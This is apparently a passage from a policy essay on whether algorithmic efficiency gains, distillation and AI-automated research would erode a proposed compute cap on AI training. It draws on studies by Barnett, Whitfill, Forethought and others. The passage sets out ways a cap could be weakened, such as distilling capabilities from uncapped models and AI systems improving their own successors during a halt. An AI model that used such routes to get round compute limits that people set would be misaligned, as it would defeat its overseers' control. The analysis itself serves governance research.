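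The measured rate of progress also depends on the method chosen as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×. For a halt, the natural baseline is the best method in use when the halt begins. The 22,000-fold figure uses the methods of 2012 as its baseline, and much of it may reflect how far LSTMs would have fallen behind.

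The draft agreement that would cap training at 10^24 FLOP would also restrict research, partly because it assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that if most of that fall depended on growing compute, a cap would hold for longer than the draft assumes and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

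The essay also argues that Gundlach and colleagues understate scale dependence by treating the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant 2×. It cites one study that estimated the gain at 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimated it at 20× at only 10^20 FLOP. These estimates are far apart, but in both studies the gain increases with compute.

### A capped model need not be tiny

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would still allow training runs larger than the ablations. The cap is nearly 80 times the compute to which the 352× figure applies, so a developer under it would keep the Transformer's full advantage. A newly discovered scale-dependent method could also provide a large gain at 10^24 FLOP.

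Sanderson and colleagues asked whether language models would keep improving if compute were frozen. They divided methods into compute-dependent ones, whose main benefit appears only in large runs, and compute-independent ones. Based on published results, the compute-dependent methods brought the largest gains, 20× to 50× for Transformers and 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts models. Two widely used compute-independent methods brought about 1.7× each.

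Sanderson and colleagues then trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two compute-dependent methods, which simplify how a Transformer relates each token to the others, made the smaller model less efficient (0.67× and 0.52×) and roughly broke even in the larger one (0.93× and 0.96×). A combination of three compute-independent methods raised the smaller model's efficiency 3.5×. They conclude that progress could continue on frozen hardware.

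That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment supports the classification only weakly. The combination that gained 3.5× in the smaller model gained just 1.8× in the larger one, so its benefit may shrink with scale. Neither compute-dependent method produced a gain at either size. The experiment covered only two sizes, and training stopped long before the models had finished learning, so the trend beyond 110 million parameters is a guess.

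The main real-world example Sanderson and colleagues give is DeepSeek-V3. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it while US export controls limited the company's access to chips. The final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed similarly or worse, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100. The researchers take this roughly 11-fold difference as a sign that better algorithms could keep raising capabilities even if compute stopped growing.

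Josephson (2025) co-authored that study, but his *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* has a different emphasis. He points out that DeepSeek's most impactful innovations were compute-dependent. On this reading, DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a developer can save in a large training run, but provides little evidence of what anyone could do with a small one.

The evidence favours Josephson's reading. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1, built on top of it, took about four times the compute that the proposed cap would allow. On a cluster of 16 such chips, the most that the draft agreement would leave unmonitored, the final run would have taken about 20 years. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips", never money. The 11-fold saving may also overstate DeepSeek's efficiency, since it is measured against Llama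 3.1-405B, one of the two models that Scher's critic called inefficient. DeepSeek was also catching up with models that already existed.

The example is still not reassuring for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a method that works at 4 × 10^24 FLOP will probably keep most of its benefit at a quarter of that compute. Efficiency gains that depend on scale undermine a low cap much less than a high one.

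### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on text from the same source, so their experiments couldn't detect gains from better data, which may be large. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, have nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but perform far better. A likely reason is that Alibaba used more data, and data much closer to the tasks people use to test models.

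In an experiment published in September 2026, researchers tried to separate the contributions of better data and better model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. They trained the recipes on the different collections, using up to 10^19 FLOP a run, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, better data over those years was worth a 12.0× increase in compute, and better recipes 3.7×. Again the gains didn't simply multiply. Together they came to about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57× a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give.

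The researchers give several reasons why 1.57× could be too low. They used no synthetic or private data, and some methods help only in larger runs or with longer texts. Much of the work on model design went into keeping very large training runs stable, which does not show up as a gain at 10^19 FLOP. The result also depends on which recipes and collections represent each year, and on the choice of tests.

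They also suspect that better data matters less for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one can absorb it and still learn what is useful. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found evidence for this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest keeping only 2 per cent of the text. A model with 15 million parameters did better when trained on four of the five filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered text, given enough training.

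Unlike gains that grow with scale, filtering helps most when compute is scarce, so a cap would leave its benefit in place. Mohri and colleagues predict that for the whole archive, some 240 trillion tokens, filtering could stop helping at around 10^30 FLOP, a million times the proposed cap. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) also found that the best filter became looser as compute grew, but according to its trend lines, the best filter at 10^23 FLOP would still keep only the top 10 per cent of one collection and the top 30 per cent of another.

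A developer under a cap could thus keep gaining from better data for a time. However, most of the newer public collections are selected from the same web archive, and selecting from a fixed stock can yield only limited gains. Whether synthetic data can get around that limit is an open question.

### What the published rates count

According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the sceptical essay that discussed nanochat, three well-known rates of 3× or 4× a year agree only by accident. The essay attributes the 2024 study's rate of 2.7× a year to the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made the second estimate, a guess of about 4× a year, which seems to include work on keeping ever larger groups of chips busy. The third rate, about 3× a year, is how fast the cost of running a model of fixed quality falls.

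The essay estimates that the core learning method, apart from the Transformer itself, has improved by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. Its breakdown of nanochat is consistent with this. Of the 100-fold saving that remains after accounting for cheaper hardware, it attributes about 8× to better data, 5× to better learning methods and 2.5× to optimisations for particular hardware. These are rough guesses, and the essay says its author has never trained a language model.

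Optimisations such as FlashAttention, which moves data around a chip's memory more efficiently, often reduce the time a training run takes without reducing the number of operations. In the larger model that Sanderson and colleagues trained, FlashAttention cut training time from 484 minutes to 320 with essentially no change in compute-equivalent gain. This doesn't help a developer under a cap on total operations, but under a cap on hardware it allows more operations with the same chips. The benefit is limited because a chip running at 30 per cent of its rated speed can become at most 3.3 times as fast without a change in the precision of its arithmetic.

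The estimates made at fixed compute are well below 3× a year. Gundlach and colleagues' figure for 10^16 FLOP and the essay's figure for learning methods alone both work out to about 1.3×, and the experiment that included data gave 1.57×. The rate would probably be higher at a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because more methods work at that scale. These estimates also leave out companies' private methods and nearly all post-training.

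Post-training could matter a lot, but little is known about how its effect depends on model scale. Forethought suspects that the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models works poorly in small models, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward success. But a cap of 10^24 FLOP may be too high for this weakness to limit progress. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which wrote the long answers in Scher's comparison, took only 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

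### Learning from a stronger model

Small models can also improve by distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) trains on answers and worked solutions written by a stronger model (the teacher). These can be cleaner and closer to the task than most of the web text the student would otherwise learn from.

Gundlach and colleagues find slow progress at small scale, whereas Mertens and colleagues found their fastest progress, the 8,000-fold fall, among small models. This apparent conflict may arise partly because the two studies measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues compare learning methods on the same text, by how well models predict the next word. Mertens and colleagues compare finished models by their test scores, which can also reflect better data, distillation and specialisation in the tested subject.

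Distillation, however, needs a teacher model. The essay on algorithmic progress proposes distillation as the main reason why running a model of fixed quality keeps getting cheaper. It argues that as the largest models improve, the small models trained on their outputs improve too, and soon pass levels that used to require a large model. A halt would break this cycle by stopping the largest models from improving. Small models could keep catching up with the best model that existed when the halt began, but would then have no stronger model to copy.

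Under Barnett's regime, people could keep using existing models trained with more compute than the cap allows. Unless the rules also banned distillation, developers could use those models as teachers to bring capped models closer to the abilities of much larger ones. This would create no new danger if no existing model is dangerous, but if one is, distillation could transfer its dangerous abilities to models that comply with the cap.

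The need for a stronger teacher has a partial exception, because a model often answers better when it computes for longer and can then be trained on those answers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts this as a form of distillation, "from more 'thinking' time to less". A developer could use a model's slow answers to teach the same model to give them quickly. One round of this would let the model do with less compute what it could already do with more. If the improved model can then solve harder problems by thinking for longer, another round might improve it further, and it is unclear where the process would stop with training compute held fixed. Much of the compute in such a cycle goes into inference, so a cap that counted only the student's training run would leave it out.

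### If small training runs were all that researchers had

The slow progress at small scale so far might be a poor guide to progress during a long halt. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because developers were scaling up at the time. Compute was growing fast, so researchers had little reason to look for methods that get the most out of a fixed amount. Under a lasting cap, such methods would become the most valuable to find, and research might turn to making better use of small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Economists call such a shift directed technical change. Sanderson and colleagues likewise expect more work on compute-independent methods if hardware becomes scarce.

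Nobody has measured how large this effect would be. Researchers have probably found some of the easy gains for small models already, since university groups have long been short of compute and companies want models that are cheap to run. But far less effort has gone into small models than into scaling. The gains of 1.3× to 1.6× a year in small runs came from research that mostly had other aims. A field that had only small runs to improve could do better, if it could still find new methods without large experiments.

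## Would algorithmic research slow down if compute were held fixed?

Researchers find better methods by testing ideas in experiments. They could keep working during a halt, but it might limit the compute available for their experiments. If that slowed their research, efficiency gains would take longer to weaken a cap on compute.

### Why experiments need compute

To find out whether a new method trains better models, a researcher has to train one model with it and another without it, often at several sizes to see whether the benefit grows or shrinks. Many ideas fail these tests. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies often put a large part of their compute into such experiments.

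Whether a compute shortage would slow research depends on how well researchers can substitute for compute. If they are good substitutes, a company with a fixed stock of chips can compensate by hiring more researchers and choosing experiments more carefully. If researchers and compute are complements, extra researchers would mostly wait for chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high for substitutes and close to zero for inputs that are useful only in fixed proportions.

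*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. In the baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, but in a version that accounts for the growing compute needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models, the elasticity is about zero, meaning they can barely replace each other. The data on research compute and wages are too limited to show which version is right. Ho and Whitfill warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions in this area are less reliable than most people realise.

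Even if the elasticity is close to zero, a halt would not stop research completely. Experiments at the scale of the largest models need more compute over time because those models keep growing. If training runs stopped growing, a fixed stock of chips could run the same number of these experiments every year, instead of fewer and fewer.

### What it took to develop 36 innovations

In his 2025 study, Barnett measured how much compute this kind of research has used. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their training in detail. For each, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware where he could.

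| Innovation | Purpose | Operations used (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | Half an hour |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of current language models | 4 × 10^19 | 2.3 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Uses a chip's memory more efficiently | 6.2 × 10^20 | 1.5 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance model size against data | 1.05 × 10^23 | About 260 days |
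| FP8-LM (2023) | Trains with less precise arithmetic | 1.08 × 10^23 | About 260 days |
| DeepSeekMoE (2024) | Mixture-of-experts design | 1.19 × 10^23 | About 290 days |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.85 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
| PTD-P (2021) | Splits training across many chips | Negligible | Needs the equivalent of about 480 H100s |

The figures in the last column are for the largest cluster the draft agreement would leave unmonitored, assumed to run at 30 per cent of its rated speed. They do not account for whether the models would fit in the chips' memory.

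About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible if each had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half would also have been possible on eight H100s, although Barnett has hardware figures for only 23 of the 36. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. For the same reason, he doubts that US export controls on chips will slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

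The proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run would not have prevented any of the 36 innovations. Multi-token prediction used the most compute, and even its experiments combined stayed below that limit. Two thirds of the innovations used less than 10^22 FLOP, so they would not have needed approval under the draft agreement. This helps explain why its drafters want to restrict research directly.

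However, Barnett finds that the compute used to develop an innovation grew 2.53× a year (95 per cent interval 1.86× to 3.38×), excluding innovations that needed a negligible amount. The speed of the hardware used grew 2.14× a year. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might then slow research, though they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

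Part of this growth probably reflects the compute researchers had available. Researchers with larger clusters run larger experiments, and in Barnett's data hardware speed and operations rise together. The trend therefore doesn't prove that research needs more compute each year.

Barnett's method underestimates how much compute research takes, for several reasons. He counts only the experiments in the final paper, not failed attempts. He also counts only the paper that introduced an innovation, although checking that the method still works in large models may take much more compute. His list leaves out post-training and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which often run the largest experiments.

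On the other hand, researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and keep the same chips running for longer. So although Barnett's figures are a minimum for the compute researchers used, they may be well above what researchers needed.

### Whether small experiments can find large gains

Barnett counts every innovation equally, but some matter far more than others. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for about 72 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, and researchers developed it on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The Chinchilla correction accounts for another 16 per cent and took about 2,600 times as much compute to develop as the Transformer. A cap at GPT-2's level would have blocked half of the innovations but at most 28 per cent of these gains.

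Researchers can discover a large gain in small experiments even if most of the benefit appears only in large training runs, as happened with the Transformer. Sanderson and colleagues make the same point about compute-dependent methods in general. Mixture-of-experts designs, for example, were useful in fairly small models before developers used them in very large ones.

Small experiments can also show that a method's advantage will grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs in very small runs. A researcher who trains models at several small sizes can extend the trend and estimate whether a larger test is worthwhile.

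But extrapolating a trend can give the wrong answer. The rule that Chinchilla corrected was also an extrapolation, and later studies traced its error partly to the small models it was based on. A researcher who could train only the smaller of Sanderson and colleagues' two models would also have abandoned the compute-dependent methods that worsened that model's performance. Josephson thinks a crux in the debate about how fast software alone could advance AI is whether key improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

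The future rate is also hard to predict because progress depends on rare discoveries. Forethought estimates that with training compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months, compared with about 8 months in the 2024 historical estimate. Nearly all of the progress at fixed compute came from the switch to Transformers. Without another discovery of similar size, progress at a fixed scale would be far slower, and nobody knows how often to expect one.

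Some kinds of innovation seem to need large experiments. To derive a scaling law, researchers have to train many models over a wide range of sizes. Testing a method for splitting training across chips takes few operations, because the method doesn't change the mathematical result, but it requires a large cluster. A strict hardware limit would block such research, though developers would also have little use for the results under that limit.

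Recent changes to model design fall in between. DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts and its method for reducing the memory used by attention each took more than 10^23 FLOP. Smaller experiments might have been enough to find the basic ideas, but probably not to show that the finished methods worked at a useful scale.

### A model in which compute sets the pace

Barnett's data show which innovations would have fitted under a cap, but not how fast researchers would produce them on a fixed budget. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model that speed in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled person would take. Between 2019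 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months.

In the model, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Efficiency improves through research, according to a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−θ) × X^λ

X is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and θ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as methods improve. The equation has no term for researchers because the model assumes that compute is the bottleneck.

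Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency depends on the ratio X^λ / A^θ. If experiment compute grows steadily, this ratio settles at a constant level, because research speeds up when efficiency lags behind and slows when it gets ahead. In the long run, efficiency therefore grows at λ/θ times the growth rate of experiment compute.

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that experiments and training each take a constant share of a company's research compute, so A and C both grow at rates proportional to the growth rate of total research compute. They infer from the steady past growth of both the time horizon and compute that each 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by a fixed percentage. The time horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute. If compute growth halved, a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would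 take 14 months to double.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this reasoning on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Models within a family use nearly the same methods, so a log-log plot of time horizon against compute should show a straight line with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation, or 95 per cent after they corrected for models with a poor balance of size and data. The line flattened slightly at the top. They don't regard the test as decisive, since it covers only two families and other theories also predict a straight line. The same approach gives an estimate of about 3.5× a year for algorithmic progress, including post-training, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.9× to 37×.

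The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, which imply slower growth from about 2028. Under these projections, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows. If the relationship flattens at high compute, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability arrives seven years late instead of two. METR has since reported faster growth in time horizons, so the forecast's delays are more informative than its dates.

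The model assumes that neither more researchers nor AI systems that do research can speed up software progress without more experiment compute, so it rules out self-sustaining software progress from the start. Its forecast delays are therefore not evidence against the possibility that software progress could sustain itself, and Whitfill and colleagues say that the model would stop being accurate if it did.

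Including human researchers in the formula changes the result only slightly, because compute has grown much faster than staff. In one estimate for OpenAI, labour has about twice the weight of compute in research, and the company's staff has grown 1.6× a year. On these figures, halving compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when labour is left out. Stopping compute growth would eventually reduce time-horizon growth by about 90 per cent.

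That long-run figure is a poor guide to the first years of a freeze. For those years, one can solve the research equation directly with X held constant. If θ is 1, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount every year instead of the same percentage. A field that had been improving threefold a year would gain 4.3× in the first three years, compared with 27× on the old trend, and 12× after ten years, compared with 59,000×. If θ is 0.5, so that ideas get harder to find less quickly, the ten-year gain is 42×. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show how research can continue for a long time while falling further behind its old trend.

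### Freezing compute in the AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a model that includes both researchers and compute. The AI Futures Model, as it is called, comes from the team that produced the AI 2027 scenario. One milestone it forecasts is the "automated coder", a system that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project.

An informal run on an unreleased version of the model's website held experiment and training compute fixed from the start of 2027. With parameters chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's makers, this delayed the automated coder from 2030 to 2039, so progress from 2027 onward was about four times slower.

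Training compute supplies roughly half of the growth in effective compute, so freezing it cuts overall progress to about half its original rate. Freezing experiment compute also slows algorithmic research to about half its normal speed, on average, over the first 12 years. With both frozen, overall progress averages about a quarter of its original rate over that period.

The estimated slowdown depends mainly on the model's assumptions about how much extra compute and extra people help research. Based on interviews and surveys, these assumptions are that ten times more experiment compute would raise research effort about 2.5-fold, while a hundred times more people would raise it only two- or threefold. Experiment compute has also been growing faster than labour, at about 3× a year compared with 2×, though the model projects that both rates will fall by 2030. In this calculation, experiment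 compute provides about 70 per cent of the growth in research effort, so freezing it would leave about 30 per cent of that growth.

The effect builds up slowly because a freeze leaves researchers with the compute they already have and takes away only later increases. Timing therefore matters a great deal. When compute stopped growing at the start of 2029 instead, the automated coder arrived in March 2031, about 2.2 years after the freeze instead of 1.2, which is a less than twofold slowdown. A rule that took compute away from researchers would act much sooner. The makers estimate that a tenfold cut in experiment compute would immediately make algorithmic progress 2.5 times slower.

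All these figures depend on uncertain inputs. The model's developers say that only some of its parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters and criticises the model's sensitivity to one of them, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon become easier. Changing this parameter could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. It probably also affects the fourfold slowdown, because a milestone that was already close would arrive before the freeze had much effect.

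### Where the three sources agree

Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow research dramatically, which seems to conflict with a fourfold slowdown. The two differ partly because the fourfold figure includes the direct loss of training compute, while algorithmic research itself slows only about twofold. Barnett also asks whether each innovation would have fitted under a cap on its own. A field might have enough compute for any one of those projects but too little to run as many of them as before.

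Barnett's data, the model from Whitfill and colleagues, and the AI Futures Model all imply that algorithmic research depends partly on compute and that limiting compute would affect it more over time. In Barnett's data, the compute behind a typical innovation rises towards any fixed cap. In both models, researchers fall further and further behind the compute they would otherwise have had. Barnett's data, the AI Futures run, and the research equation that Whitfill and colleagues use also suggest that research would continue under a freeze.

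The two models' agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both describe research with the same kind of equation. If a scarcity of compute pushed researchers towards methods that need fewer experiments, both models would overestimate the slowdown.

The slowdown also depends on what would have happened without a halt. Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow anyway, because larger projects require new data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories. It estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the result. On current trends, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035. Even without a halt, researchers would then run fewer or smaller experiments than they would if current trends continued, so a halt would reduce their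 experiments by less.

Both models hold the compute available for experiments fixed, which many halts would not do. A cap on the size of individual training runs would let a developer run any number of smaller experiments on a growing stock of chips. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of a company's research compute. The other nine tenths could keep growing under such a cap. To slow algorithmic research as much as the models predict, a halt would have to limit developers' hardware, their total computing operations or the production of new chips.

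## What changes when AI systems do the research?

A cap on training compute limits new models, but developers can keep running existing ones. If those models can do AI research, developers can use them during the halt to look for ways to train their successors with less compute. Each improvement allows a more capable model to be trained under the cap, and that model may be a better researcher. With compute frozen, human researchers fall further behind their earlier rate of progress each year, but AI researchers might avoid this slowdown because their discoveries can increase their own research capacity.

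That workforce could be very large. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how much research OpenAI's existing chips could do if AI systems matched human experts at AI research and needed no more computing power to run than today's systems. The company can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate counts as one researcher's day of work. On these assumptions, the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. Current models don't yet match experts in all areas of AI research, so the estimate applies only once a model does.

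### When progress feeds itself

A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress that sustains itself without more hardware. Researchers usually model it with hardware held fixed, because new chips and data centres take years to build. A strict halt would also fix hardware, so these models apply to a halt too.

They start from the same kind of research equation that Whitfill and colleagues used, with research labour in place of experiment compute:

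dA/dt ∝ A^(1−θ) × H^λ

H is the amount of research labour, human or artificial. As before, A is efficiency, λ measures how much extra input helps, and θ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns to research, r = λ/θ, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so if r is 2, doubling the effort quadruples efficiency.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research, and a gain in efficiency lets the same chips do proportionally more of it. H then rises in step with A, and the equation becomes

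growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−θ)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than θ and growth speeds up as A rises, because each improvement adds more research labour than the next, harder improvement requires. If r is below 1, each improvement adds less labour than the next one requires, and growth slows.

Chan and colleagues consider a case where λ is 1.40 and θ is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. They assume the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. The table compares this case with one where r is exactly 1 and an illustrative one where λ is only 0.70.

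| | r ≈ 1.4 | r = 1 | r ≈ 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.6 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 6.9 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 25 months |
| All nine (a 512-fold gain) | 17 months | 3.4 years | 9.3 years |

By the end of the first case, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Even in the fading case, efficiency rises 512-fold in less than ten years, which would weaken a cap.

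Accelerating progress can't continue indefinitely, because AI will eventually reach physical and computational limits. Chan and colleagues also warn that economists have tested such equations on growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than growth in an intelligence explosion.

### Estimates on both sides of 1

The evidence on r comes from research done by people. Ho and Whitfill compared progress in three AI subfields with the number of people publishing in them, and their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only one excludes values below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) took an optimistic view of the loop's potential strength, arguing from the empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

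Measuring research input by the number of researchers attributes gains to them that also required compute. Ho and Whitfill tried an alternative based on AI companies, which gives experiment compute about two thirds of the weight in research and labour the rest. If labour can grow but compute can't, the return falls by about two thirds, to below 1.

When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, a simpler way to estimate r is to divide the first growth rate by the second. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. Any error in the measured rate of efficiency gains therefore causes an error in r. If research effort still triples, Ho's guess of 10× a year makes r about 2.1. The 1.57× a year from the experiment with small training runs makes it 0.4, and Whitfill's revision to about 1.12× makes it 0.1.

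Ho, writing for Epoch AI, says that moving from 3× to 10× a year should raise estimates of r several-fold. Under this formula, r only slightly more than doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of the yearly multiple. He also sees a reason to lower r. If much of the measured progress came from running a few scale-dependent methods with increasing compute, existing estimates wrongly attribute gains from scaling to researchers' work.

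A halt would remove that scaling, so the lower value of r applies. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute were held constant. This would halve r, which the essay accepts could very plausibly block an explosion. The concession is somewhat more credible because the essay otherwise argues that an explosion would overcome its obstacles. Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before studying the question, but he still gives roughly a 15 per cent chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in a year once AI automates the research.

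These models also assume that enough copies of a mediocre researcher can replace an excellent one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* drops this assumption and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit total research output. At the paper's value for how easily tasks can substitute for one another, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited compute could raise output to only about 6 times what the human staff could achieve. If AI can do 90 per cent of them, the limit is about 370 times. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, with less compute for each.

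An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency. The paper estimates 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of its simulations. The rate of efficiency gains affects this result most. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

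The 49 per cent figure is probably too high for a halt. The paper takes its rates of efficiency progress from years when training runs were growing, and its model doesn't account for a shortage of compute for training or experiments.

### Can AI researchers do without more experiments?

Millions of AI systems doing research would be of little use if they all had to wait for the same chips to test their ideas. Whether they would have to wait depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimated this elasticity from how four AI companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and got conflicting results. A company that responds by using far more compute per employee is treating the two as substitutes.

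The estimated elasticity is 2.58 in the baseline model and −0.10 in a second model, where experiments must grow along with the largest AI models. Economic theory rules out a negative value, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

AI labour can keep accelerating research as long as the elasticity and r are both above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require discoveries to make further discoveries so much easier that a fixed staff of human researchers could have set it off, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

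Their data can't settle which model is right. They have 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs 10 per cent. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time would, and the second model is especially sensitive to such changes.

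Even a real bottleneck may leave room for a large acceleration. Tom Davidson of Forethought examines the economists' argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. Under a formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold, which would fit a year's progress into about twelve days.

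Chan, Davidson and colleagues describe several ways around a shortage of experiments. AI researchers might get better at predicting large training runs from small ones, find approaches that need less compute, or make some advances without experiments. More efficient software could also reduce the compute each experiment needs, but this is less promising if experiments have to resemble the largest permitted training run. Whitfill and Wu point out that efficiency gains improve training runs and experiments equally, so the number of full-size experiments a company can run stays the same.

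Forethought identifies two ways that data could also slow AI researchers down. Current models learned today's methods from a vast amount of human writing and code, but nobody will have written much about methods that AI has only just invented. Improving training data will also become harder once it has to be better than anything human experts can produce. Developers could have models think for longer and train on the results, but this would require more inference.

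The essay argues that these problems would delay each step by a similar proportion. If every doubling in the r ≈ 1.4 column took 50 per cent longer, the first three would take 6.8, 5.1 and 3.9 months, so progress would be slower but still accelerating. According to the essay, data problems are unlikely to make an explosion take more than twice as long. This argument is based on reasoning, not measurement, and it assumes that the proportional delay doesn't grow from one step to the next.

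### How much research AI did in 2026

Anthropic publishes the most explicit figure for automated research, which is the share of its research and development work that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic said in September that it used its own models to make the ratings.

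The 26 per cent figure measures how much of the work AI systems do, not how fast the research advances. If the remaining tasks take as long as before and hold up everything else, automating a quarter of the work may save little time. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, concluded in 2026 that the effect on the speed of AI progress was still unclear. They think compute shortages or diminishing returns might leave capabilities growing at their current rate even as automation increases.

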